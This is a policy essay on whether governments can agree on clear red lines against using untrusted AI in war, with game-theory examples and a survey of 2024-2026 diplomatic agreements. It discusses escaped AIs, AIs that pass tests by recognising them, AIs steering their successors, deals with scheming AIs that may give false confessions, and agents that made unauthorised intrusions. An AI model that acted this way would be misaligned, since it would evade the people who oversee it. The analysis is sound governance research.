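*Explaining Limited Conflicts* (Kilgour and Zagare, 2007) gives two conditions for a barrier to stand out in Schelling's sense. Both sides must know completely and accurately whether someone has crossed it, and crossing it must escalate the conflict substantially. A nuclear explosion meets both conditions. Using an untrusted AI to draft a battle plan usually fails the first, and using one to correct a supply list also fails the second.

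| | Gas | Nuclear weapons | Mercenaries | Help from untrusted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible effect | Usually, through injuries and residues | Yes | The fighters are visible, but not their motives | Rarely |
| Distinct object | Sarin is, chlorine is not | Yes | No | No, because a trusted AI can look the same |
| Use when the norm took shape | Heavy in one war, with few everyday uses | Two bombs | Common for centuries, then much rarer | Already routine |
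| Danger to the user | Wind can carry it back | Retaliation | They may turn on their employer | It may turn on its user |

AI help most resembles the use of mercenaries, where the line was easiest to evade. Like a mercenary, an AI can do work that a loyal soldier could also do, and what makes it objectionable is largely hidden. AI help lacks most of the features that helped governments recognise breaches of the norms against gas and nuclear weapons.

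Retaliation in kind is also less useful with untrusted AI than it was with gas. If A had used gas on B, B could have responded with gas and hurt mainly A. But if B responds to A's use of an untrusted AI by using one too, it adds to the danger for both.

The danger an untrusted AI poses to its own user makes the norm easier to support. An army normally loses by giving up a useful weapon, but a government that refuses an untrusted AI also protects itself. This gives A's own generals a reason to support the norm, if they believe the warnings. But Wagner shows that a government can know its helper might be disloyal and still think it can manage the risk.

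Heavy use doesn't necessarily destroy a norm either. The norm against gas grew stronger after a war in which armies had used it constantly. But after 1918, armies could put their gas in storage and carry on without it. A's navy would still want its AI to run the payroll, repair software and order food, and could then ask the same AI for a battle plan.

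## Which narrower lines would be clearer?

A and B could let their navies use AI for the payroll and forbid only a few acts that are more dangerous or easier to recognise than the rest. The table describes six such lines. Governments have endorsed a version of the first, and researchers have proposed versions of several others.

| Line | A plain breach | The nearest permitted act | The likeliest way round it |
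|---|---|---|---|
| No AI in the decision to use nuclear weapons | An AI launches a missile by itself | An AI detects an attack and recommends a reply, and the president gives the order | The president approves whatever the AI recommends |
| No dealings with an AI outside its operator's control | B rents servers to an AI that escaped from A | B enlists the AI it already runs | B moves the escaped AI into its own data centre and calls it controlled |
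| No resources, rights or promises to an AI in return for help | A gives its AI a data centre as payment for a war plan | A buys more chips so that the AI can plan faster | A makes the AI a promise that nobody else hears |
| No AI directing the development of its successors | An AI designs and trains the next model without asking anyone | An AI proposes each step and an engineer approves it | The engineer approves every step unread |
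| No training above a computing limit | A uses ten times the permitted computation | A stops just below the limit | A finds better algorithms and gets a stronger model from the same computation |
| No use of a model that outside evaluators have not examined | A's navy uses a model that only A's engineers have tested | The navy uses a model that evaluators examined and criticised | A alters the model after the examination |

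### The order to launch

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the first line when they met in Lima in November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary included the same point. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it the first such statement by the two countries.

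They managed this despite deep suspicion. The Los Angeles Times reports that at talks in Switzerland earlier that year, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Sullivan told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". A line without numbers or inspectors leaves less room for a trap, which may be why both sides accepted this one. Neither government was eager to let an AI launch its missiles, which probably also helped.

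Even this line has two versions. The Los Angeles Times describes the accord as keeping AI out of nuclear "command and control", which usually includes the sensors and communications that leaders rely on. The wording in the readout covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Using AI to search radar data for incoming missiles would breach the first version but not the second.

Broader lines leave much more to interpret. After Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the result in two ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Sending one patrol boat into the strait might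 fall under the first description but not the second. The Chinese state news agency's account, as given in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), was even more general, reporting only that Xi said AI should remain under human control. No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

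The nuclear line is clearer because everyone can identify a nuclear weapon, but it addresses little of the danger in the strait. A and B could both obey it while their AIs planned the campaign and ran their networks. The line could also become a formality, because a president with six minutes to respond to an attack and only an AI's reading of the radar to go on might do what the AI recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, warned in VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations if nobody clearly defines which decisions belong to humans. B could not see this happening in A's command bunker.

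### Escaped AIs and paid AIs

A ban on dealing with AIs outside their operators' control would apply to the escaped systems that Shulman imagined. Its advantage is that the victim is also the government with the best evidence. If B shelters an AI that escaped from A, A has a copy to compare with it and a strong reason to tell C and D. With most other kinds of AI help, the government that broke the norm holds the evidence.

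But A would first have to notice the escape, and control can be partial. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI could presumably have shut them down, but it didn't know what they were doing. People could reasonably disagree about whether those agents were outside OpenAI's control.

B could also claim that an escaped AI has an operator again as soon as it runs in B's data centre. A rule that nobody may run an AI unless its developer released it to them would close this loophole, much like the rule against receiving stolen goods. Rivals may still find this rule hard to keep, because governments have traditionally welcomed defectors who bring the enemy's secrets.

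The line against paying AIs covers giving them rights, resources or promises, and some of these are easier for others to see. A legislature that gives AIs rights does so in public. Resources are more ambiguous, because a data centre that A uses to run its AI looks the same from outside as one that the AI controls. A promise may leave no trace except in a log that A holds. The "rewards" that developers use in training are only numbers that a program uses to adjust the model, and the AI can't save or spend them, though C might still wonder whether they count as payment.

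This line covers part of the danger, since an AI with its own money or computers is harder to stop. But an unpaid AI with the navy's passwords could be just as dangerous.

### Interviews about automated AI research

An AI that directs the development of its successors could pass its own aims on to them, or make them much more capable before anyone understands them. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them about this prospect in August and September 2025. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies or nonprofits. Twenty named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

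The researchers nonetheless split over red lines for it. Field and colleagues defined these as limits that should trigger a big response by developers or governments. Almost all the researchers favoured some form of transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research, and five clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits.

Even supporters of red lines saw problems. One researcher at a leading company thought verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". A former company researcher said a line could hold back useful work if drawn too early and would be useless if drawn too late. A forecaster argued that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to prevent.

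For example, one professor suggested that it would be a significant milestone if an AI could write 10,000 lines of code without an error. If A and B made this their limit, an AI that made one mistake in every 9,000 lines would stay below it, even if it chose all of A's research projects. Another AI might write perfect code and cross the limit without ever choosing a project. A rule of "no AI directing research" would separate these two cases correctly, but A and B could argue indefinitely about what "directing" means.

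Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a similar trade-off in relaxing an AI treaty, where conditions that are easier to verify tend to reflect the remaining risk less accurately. Finke ranks accuracy above verifiability, which makes sense for governments that can take months to decide together. C and D may need the opposite ranking, because each must decide whether to punish A without being sure what the other will do. One of the former company researchers called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which is close to the usual argument for a bright line.

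The study is better evidence about which arguments researchers find plausible than about how many accept them. Field and colleagues didn't choose participants at random, and people who think about automated research were probably more likely to take part. A single researcher identified the themes in the interviews, and an AI, Claude, sorted participants' positions for the charts.

A line on directing research could also weaken without anyone rewriting it. Suppose five engineers each spend eight hours a day reviewing experiments that an AI proposes. If it proposes 200 a day, they have 12 minutes for each. At 2,000 a day, they have 72 seconds. Field and colleagues quote a rule, proposed by scientists at a meeting in Beijing, that forbids an AI from copying or improving itself without "explicit human approval". The engineers would be giving that approval in both cases.

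Outsiders would probably see little of this. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies with models that can do AI research to keep them for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release.

### A number for training

Computing limits avoid arguments about what "directing" means. The most detailed proposal is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its draft treaty measures training in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The H100 in the last row is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

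| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training an existing model further with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training a model with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Linking chips with more computing power than 16 H100s | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

The rules support each other because a group of chips small enough to avoid monitoring could hardly train a banned model. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

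Scher and colleagues say that readers should treat their numbers only as guesses. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit training computation instead. That limit becomes a worse substitute over time because, on the estimate they cite, better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability to about a third each year. After two years, a model trained at the limit could match one that needs nine times as much computation today. After a little over four years, 10²² FLOP would be enough to match a model at today's limit, and the draft lets anyone train below that level without approval.

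The draft therefore also restricts research on better algorithms, which is harder to check than chips. It lets the head of a technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. Keeping the change after that requires both the United States and China to agree, so neither country could move the line alone. But if the limit has to fall every year to stay equally strict, it has no natural stopping place.

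A and B might also think of numbers other than 10²⁴. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties for models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶. These laws have different purposes, but B could find one of their numbers more natural than 10²⁴.

A numerical limit can work if both sides trust the measurement. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Each side at first relied on its own estimates, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the limit, based on disputed readings of seismic waves. The treaty came into force only in 1990, after the two countries had agreed on better ways to measure explosions at each other's test sites. Inspectors at A's and B's data centres would serve the same purpose.

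The draft also avoids the problem of motive that weakened the ban on mercenaries. If a developer exceeds the limits without permission, the other parties are to assume that it aims to build superintelligence, so C and D wouldn't have to prove what A intended. But the draft allows exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and A could describe a forbidden project as one of these.

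The greatest weakness of a computing limit for A and B is that they have already trained their AIs. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous system, because controlling the use of an existing one would take more invasive measures. A limit on training could stop the two governments from building more dangerous AIs, but it wouldn't keep their present ones out of the war.

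### Models that outsiders have examined

The last line does apply to existing AIs. Its main attraction is that evaluators could publish a list of the models they have examined, which both C and D could read. The evaluators could also record a short code calculated from each model's files, which would change if anyone altered the model. An inspector could then check whether the AI in A's headquarters was on the list without judging how trustworthy it was.

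But examining an AI doesn't make it trustworthy. A navy could comply by using GPT-6 Astra, which made unauthorised attacks in the AI Security Institute's simulations. Changing "examined" to "passed" would match the danger more closely, but A and B would then have to agree on a pass mark, and a disloyal AI might recognise the tests and behave well to pass them.

They would also have to agree on the evaluators. B has little reason to accept an examination by A's institute, and A wouldn't want B's experts to study the AI that plans its campaigns. Evaluators from C and D would be a compromise if both sides trusted them to keep military secrets. Each update would also need a new examination, so if A changes its model every week, it will want an exception for small changes.

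### How the six lines compare

| Line | Distinct in kind? | The only obvious choice? | Can others see a breach? | Does it track the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear decisions | Yes, for the final order | Nearly | Hardly ever | Only a small part of it |
| AIs outside their operator's control | Mostly | Nearly | Sometimes, if the operator is looking | Well for escaped AIs, but not for A's and B's own |
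| Resources, rights and promises | Rights are, the others less so | Fairly | Rights, yes; promises, no | In part |
| AI directing its successors | No | No | Rarely | Closely |
| Computing limit | No | No | Yes, with inspectors | Loosely, and less each year |
| Outside examination | Yes | Only with agreed evaluators | Yes, with inspectors | Loosely |

For governments that won't accept inspectors, the most promising line is probably the one on AIs outside their operators' control. It is fairly simple, and a government that refuses to deal with an escaped AI also protects itself. If A and B accepted inspectors, compulsory examination would help them more, because it applies to the AIs they are tempted to use.

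Even an imperfect line of this kind could be worth having. Suppose outside examination led A and B to fix some faults and halved the risk from each enlisted AI, from 20% to 10%. If both still enlisted their AIs, the chance of a takeover would fall from 36% to 19%, and each government's expected payoff would rise from about 1.9 to about 2.4. But if only one government enlisted its AI, that government's expected payoff would also rise, from 4 to 4.5. Examination would therefore make enlisting more tempting, and a total ban would need a heavier penalty to enforce it.

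### What a strict ban would forbid

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines as examples of treaties that prohibit a danger instead of managing it. Armies could give up these weapons and still do most of their work. A strict ban on untrusted AI would take away much more, especially if "untrusted" covers every AI that nobody has shown to be safe.

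The ban would, for example, take away AI's help with defence, such as finding holes in A's own naval networks before an attacker did. Even if A and B both obeyed the ban, a criminal group or a third state could still use AI to attack them. Hugging Face relied on AI to reconstruct the attack on its systems quickly, and a navy that had to do such work by hand might lose control of its ships.

An exception for defence seems reasonable, but the same knowledge often serves both defence and attack. If A and B run the same software, an AI that finds a flaw in it while defending A's network has also found a flaw in B's. A and B could instead base the exception on whose network the AI enters, which is easier to check than its purpose. But A could still pass what the AI found to its own hackers to use against B.

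Whether a total ban is better than a narrower line can depend on the value of the harmless help it rules out. In the strait, each government gets 3 if both refrain. Suppose a total ban also deprives each of them of help with office work and network defence worth 0.7, leaving 2.3. This is better than the 1.9 they get with no limit, but slightly worse than the 2.4 they get with compulsory examination. The total ban is better than examination only if the lost help is worth less than about 0.6. These figures assume that both sides obey whichever line they choose. If they would obey only the total ban, it is better than having no limit as long as the lost help is worth less than about 1.1.

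Scher and colleagues accept that their proposal would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and give up the American lead, but they think the risk of extinction justifies this. One participant in the interviews by Field and colleagues worried that a society might ban an ability that turns out to be "not that big of a deal" and harm itself by blocking further progress. These losses are hard to estimate in advance, so a ban with a review date may be easier to accept than a permanent one.

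### Deals with an AI that might be disloyal

A strict ban could also remove a way of making AI safer. Some researchers think people should offer deals to AIs that may be misaligned. In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris consider AIs that hide their real aims but are still too weak to take over. People could offer such an AI something in return for revealing its aims or doing honest safety research.

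An example with invented numbers shows why it might accept. Suppose A's AI values ruling the world at 100 and being replaced at 0, and expects its developers to replace it if they discover its aims. If it has a 10% chance of taking over, trying is worth 10 to it on average. In exchange for a confession, A might offer it something worth 20, such as a promise to preserve it and later spend some money on its goals. The AI does better by accepting if it is more than 50% sure that A will keep its word. If its chance of taking over rises to 30%, it should refuse even if it trusts A completely. Deals of this size can therefore work only while the AI is fairly weak, and only if A is known for keeping its promises.

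Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that basic legal rights would give an AI something to lose from a conflict. An AI that could own property and enforce contracts could trade with people in small, repeated exchanges.

The argument for deals is strongest when A would otherwise keep running an AI it suspects, since the AI is no safer if it stays silent. But a misaligned AI might take the payment, confess to something minor and keep its real plans secret. A confession is most useful if A can test it, for example if the AI reveals a fault it hid in A's software. Scher and colleagues are also sceptical about relying on misaligned AIs to automate safety research, because they think people are unlikely to get the necessary work from them and would find it hard to have justified confidence in the result.

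Deals also create a problem between rivals, because if A gives its AI money, B can't tell whether A is paying for a confession or a battle plan. A might pay for both under the same contract. B could respond by offering its own AI a deal, or by offering A's AI a better one. The two governments would then be bidding for the loyalty of AIs they don't trust, and the AIs would gain resources whichever side won.

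A and B could allow only deals that they register with C and D. Those two states could read the terms and hold the payment until the war was over, so that the AI couldn't spend it on the campaign. A and B could also limit payments to things that give an AI no immediate power, such as storing a copy of it. Witnesses would then have to check whether a deal was registered, which is simpler than working out what it was for. But B would still have to worry that A had made a second, secret deal with the same AI.

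## Can a declaration or agreement create a focal line?

Registered deals, outside examination and a total ban all require A and B to have the same rule in mind, but they can't tell from the technology alone which rule to choose. People sometimes supply a cue. An outsider can propose a line, a government can publicly promise to respect one, and a precedent or a shared name can draw attention to one. An official body can also publish what several governments privately suspect. By November 2026, governments and campaigners had tried versions of most of these methods on AI.

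### A proposal from outside

Schelling gave the example of a bystander who steps into a jammed crossroads and starts directing the cars. He has no authority, and he makes some drivers wait longer than others. The drivers follow his signals anyway, because they need a common source of directions and even those who wait longest do better than they would in the jam.

C could do the same for A and B. In the earlier example with two competing lines, B wanted to ban all AI, A wanted to ban only AI that commands weapons, and each could expect about 2.3 if both chose at random whether to hold out. Suppose C publicly proposes the total ban. A should accept if it is more than about 73% sure that B will follow the proposal. B needs to be only about 27% sure that A will follow it, because B prefers the total ban. C could also toss a coin in public to choose between the two lines. If both sides follow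 the result, each can expect 3 before the toss, although one of them will get only 2.5.

C's proposal changes what A and B expect of each other, but it doesn't reduce what either would gain by breaching alone, so someone still has to punish breaches. It also has to be the only proposal. If D recommends the other line on the same day, A and B again have no shared expectation about which line to follow.

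The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched around the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. It set a date but left governments to choose the lines. That December, 76 experts from 16 countries met in London to discuss what the lines might be. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports that they identified seven areas:

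- large-scale manipulation and children's safety
- loss of control
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- offensive hacking
- AI control of critical infrastructure
- autonomous weapons and military escalation
- human rights and justice

For loss of control alone, they discussed bans on AIs updating themselves while running, on AIs having direct access to their own hardware and to large financial or cloud services, and on hidden communication between AIs. The Future Society, which helped launch the call, notes that these ideas gained support but not full consensus.

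So the experts agreed more on subjects than on lines. If each of the seven areas had three equally good candidates, two governments that each picked one at random to start with would have a 1 in 21 chance of matching. The experts also foresaw two of the difficulties that A and B face. AI was already helping to improve AI, so any limit on this would look arbitrary. And governments would probably cite national security to claim that superficial human oversight was enough. As of late November 2026, none of the agreements described below was close to meeting the call's deadline.

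### Promises made in public

By making a public promise, A shows B which line it has in mind and gives itself something to lose by crossing it. In the original table, A gains 1 by enlisting its AI alone. Suppose A would lose votes and trade worth 2 if others found out that it had broken its promise. This would deter A if they were sure to find out. If they notice only 40% of breaches, A's expected loss is 0.8, so it still gains by breaking the promise. The loss upon discovery would have to be more than 2.5 to deter A.

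At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a declaration on military AI. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. Asia Financial reports that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma in which governments wanted responsible limits but didn't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did.

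About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed an earlier, more modest "blueprint for action". Yasmin Afina, a researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. This suggests that clearer wording can lose signatures. But tensions between the United States and Europe also made some countries hesitate, so it's hard to tell how much the wording mattered.

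Most of the signatories resemble C and D more than A and B, since they don't have the most powerful AIs. They could still help by promising to respond together if another country broke the line. But the principles Asia Financial lists concern how each signatory runs its own forces. They include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. Signatories also agreed to share information about their oversight, but only where consistent with national security. In a war, A could use that exception to withhold nearly everything B wanted to know.

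On 9 November 2026, seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed a common text when France's president, Emmanuel Macron, held an online meeting of governments and developers. According to Libnanews (2026), developers promised to disclose known risks and to prepare ways of interrupting their models. Evaluations are to cover loss of control as well as malicious use. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models.

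These companies know far more about their AIs than most governments do, so their disclosures could be valuable to C and D. But a developer would choose what to disclose about its own product. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also showed that opponents can use a company's warnings against it, which makes this promise harder to keep.

### Precedents that each side remembers differently

With a precedent, each government knows that the other has accepted a similar limit before, so the next proposal looks less like a trap. But a precedent doesn't settle how far the limit extends. The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons was a precedent for the agreement Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, yet the later agreement is much less clear.

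The two governments described the result separately. Bessent said that AI should take no "major military actions" on its own, Reuters reports. The Chinese account referred only to keeping AI under human control. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, points out that the Chinese account mentions no specific limits on military systems. It also asks whether a commander would have to approve a whole operation or every strike. On 28 November, Udinmwen reported that the governments still had to decide which operations were "major".

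The leaders also agreed to develop an action plan for "strategic stability". Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* notes that the plan's contents and timetable were unspecified and that Beijing's account contained no binding agreement on AI. Trump's position was unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a report that he said both leaders wanted regulations, while VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

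If the United States later let an AI choose targets within an operation that a general had approved, China might call this a breach and the United States might disagree. Without a joint text, neither could point to agreed wording to settle the argument. The understanding may still have some value, because a president who has praised a limit in public will find it more embarrassing to reject it outright, even if he can interpret it loosely.

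### A name for what both sides reject

A shared name can make people think of different things as one category, as "weapons of mass destruction" did after 1948. The parties no longer have to describe the category every time, and each can expect the others to recognise it. But the name alone doesn't define the category's limits.

In September 2026, the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese list of results, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), still uses "AI" in the name of their new forum, the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

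The name "super intelligence" wouldn't help A and B even if both adopted it, because American officials use it for AI in general. It covers a program that corrects supply lists as well as one that plans a war. A and B need a name for only the AIs they should refuse. "Untrusted AI" is meant to do this, but each government can decide differently which AIs it covers. "Escaped AI" is narrower and easier to picture, so it would probably work better.

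### "Meaningful human control"

Diplomats have tried for much longer to limit autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without anyone approving each strike. Countries have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. The British campaign group Article 36 proposed in 2013 that humans keep "meaningful human control" over attacks. The phrase spread widely, and the International Committee of the Red Cross was still using it in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) during the review conference in November 2026.

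Governments readily agree to "meaningful control" because few want to argue against it. Suppose A's navy sends drones to patrol the strait. An officer might look at each target for 20 seconds before approving a strike. She might instead choose the area and the type of target in advance, then let the drones attack for six hours. Or she might let them choose everything while she keeps a switch that can stop them. A could call any of these "meaningful control", and B could endorse the phrase while rejecting all but the first.

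Governments have chosen wording that leaves them room to act. A 2012 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves the Pentagon to decide what is appropriate. In 2018, China said it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them partly as weapons that nobody could stop once they had started, which few armies would want.

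Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that before the 2026 conference, experts from the member states had agreed on elements of a possible text, but not on whether it would be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The Greek site InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that the delegates argued over a few words for hours on the last night and finished after 4 a.m.

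They gave the experts two more years to develop a text and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted the result and urged governments to act on a recent General Assembly committee resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* reports that the conference's president, Julien Thöni, said countries would write the text first and then decide whether all, some or none of it would be binding.

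The convention works by consensus among 128 parties, which helps explain the vague language. If each party independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, all of them would accept it only about 28% of the time. In practice governments influence each other, but a drafter still has a strong reason to choose words that no party needs to reject.

Starting with a vague phrase can be reasonable. It keeps opponents negotiating and gives experts something to define, and the elements they agree on may become the start of a line. But armies have kept developing autonomous weapons while the diplomats talk. Under the same convention, governments agreed on a much clearer rule in 1995, when they banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies had barely begun to use such lasers and could keep other kinds, such as range finders. A ban on autonomous weapons would require them to give up more,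 and what it prohibited would be less distinct.

A and B have even more reason than diplomats to be careful with vague words. Diplomats can return to an unclear phrase next year, but C and D may have to decide within days whether A has crossed the line.

### Warnings between two governments

In September 2026, the United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. If an American company's AI accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, an early warning through this channel might persuade Beijing that Washington hadn't ordered an attack. But in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it hadn't ordered one.

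On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements didn't specify which incidents would require a warning, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. The two governments had scheduled their next round of talks, led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news group UDN.

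Experts have suggested different thresholds. In interviews with VOA, the technology consultant Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The OpenAI agent's break-in to the Australian Medicare portal would probably meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's, because the agent apparently saw no patients' records and caused no such harm.

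Triolo also thought that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. Washington can't warn Beijing about a break-in that the responsible company hasn't noticed or reported. The larger limitation for A and B is that a government has a reason to report an accident, but no reason to report its own decision to enlist an untrusted AI. If A detected B's breach and complained through a private channel, C and D still wouldn't know about it.

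### One finding that everyone can read

A public body could reach the other witnesses. Suppose four neutral states watch A, which breaks the norm in 20% of cases. As in the earlier example, each independently catches 40% of breaches and raises a false alarm in 2% of the other cases. They send their reports to a joint body, which publishes a finding whenever at least two states report a breach.

| | Breaches caught | Share of accusations that are correct |
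|---|---|---|
| One state on its own | 40% | 83% |
| The joint body | 52% | 98% |

The body would catch more breaches and make far fewer false accusations. Its findings would also give the four states the same knowledge, much as a shared meter makes a threshold enforceable. That would let them agree in advance to impose sanctions after a finding. But they would have to give the body secret intelligence, and A's friends could dispute what it published. The body would also need a definition of the breach, or its members would report different things.

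Existing institutions do only part of this work. The Paris text provides for a public directory of evaluation results that aren't sensitive. This could give C and D the same evidence about a model, but the results that matter most to a war would often be too sensitive to include. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places such as the European Union, Brazil and Kenya that have no leading AI developer of their own. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI there had the power to act on what they found. Other governments could act on a published finding, but they would have to agree beforehand to do so.

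### Which of these texts address untrusted help?

| Text or talks | What it covers | Would it stop A from enlisting its AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals from the Global Call's London workshop | Among others, an AI's access to hardware, money and hidden channels | Only some ways of doing so |
| Military AI declaration, February 2026 | Human responsibility, testing and training | No, though an honest risk assessment might |
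| Paris text, November 2026 | What developers test and disclose | No |
| US–China dialogue and channel | Talks about risks, and warnings of incidents | No |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | No |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Weapons that select and attack targets | No, if the AI only plans |

Judging by the published accounts, none of these texts includes a call for governments to refuse help from an AI they distrust. The London proposals come closest. Keeping advanced AIs away from large financial and cloud services would make it harder for A to reward its AI with a data centre, but the AI could still write A's war plan.

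National laws may not be a better starting point. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions address what someone does with an AI nearly four times as often as what the AI can do. A norm against enlisting untrusted AI would fit this pattern because it restricts what a government does. But only 22% of the provisions they examined were in binding law, and a government can exempt its own navy from the laws it writes.

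The Shenzhen understanding could even make the forbidden help easier to excuse. Suppose A's AI plans the seizure of the strait, including the date and every ship's task. An admiral reads a two-page summary, also written by the AI, and gives the order. A could truthfully say that a human was involved in the decision.
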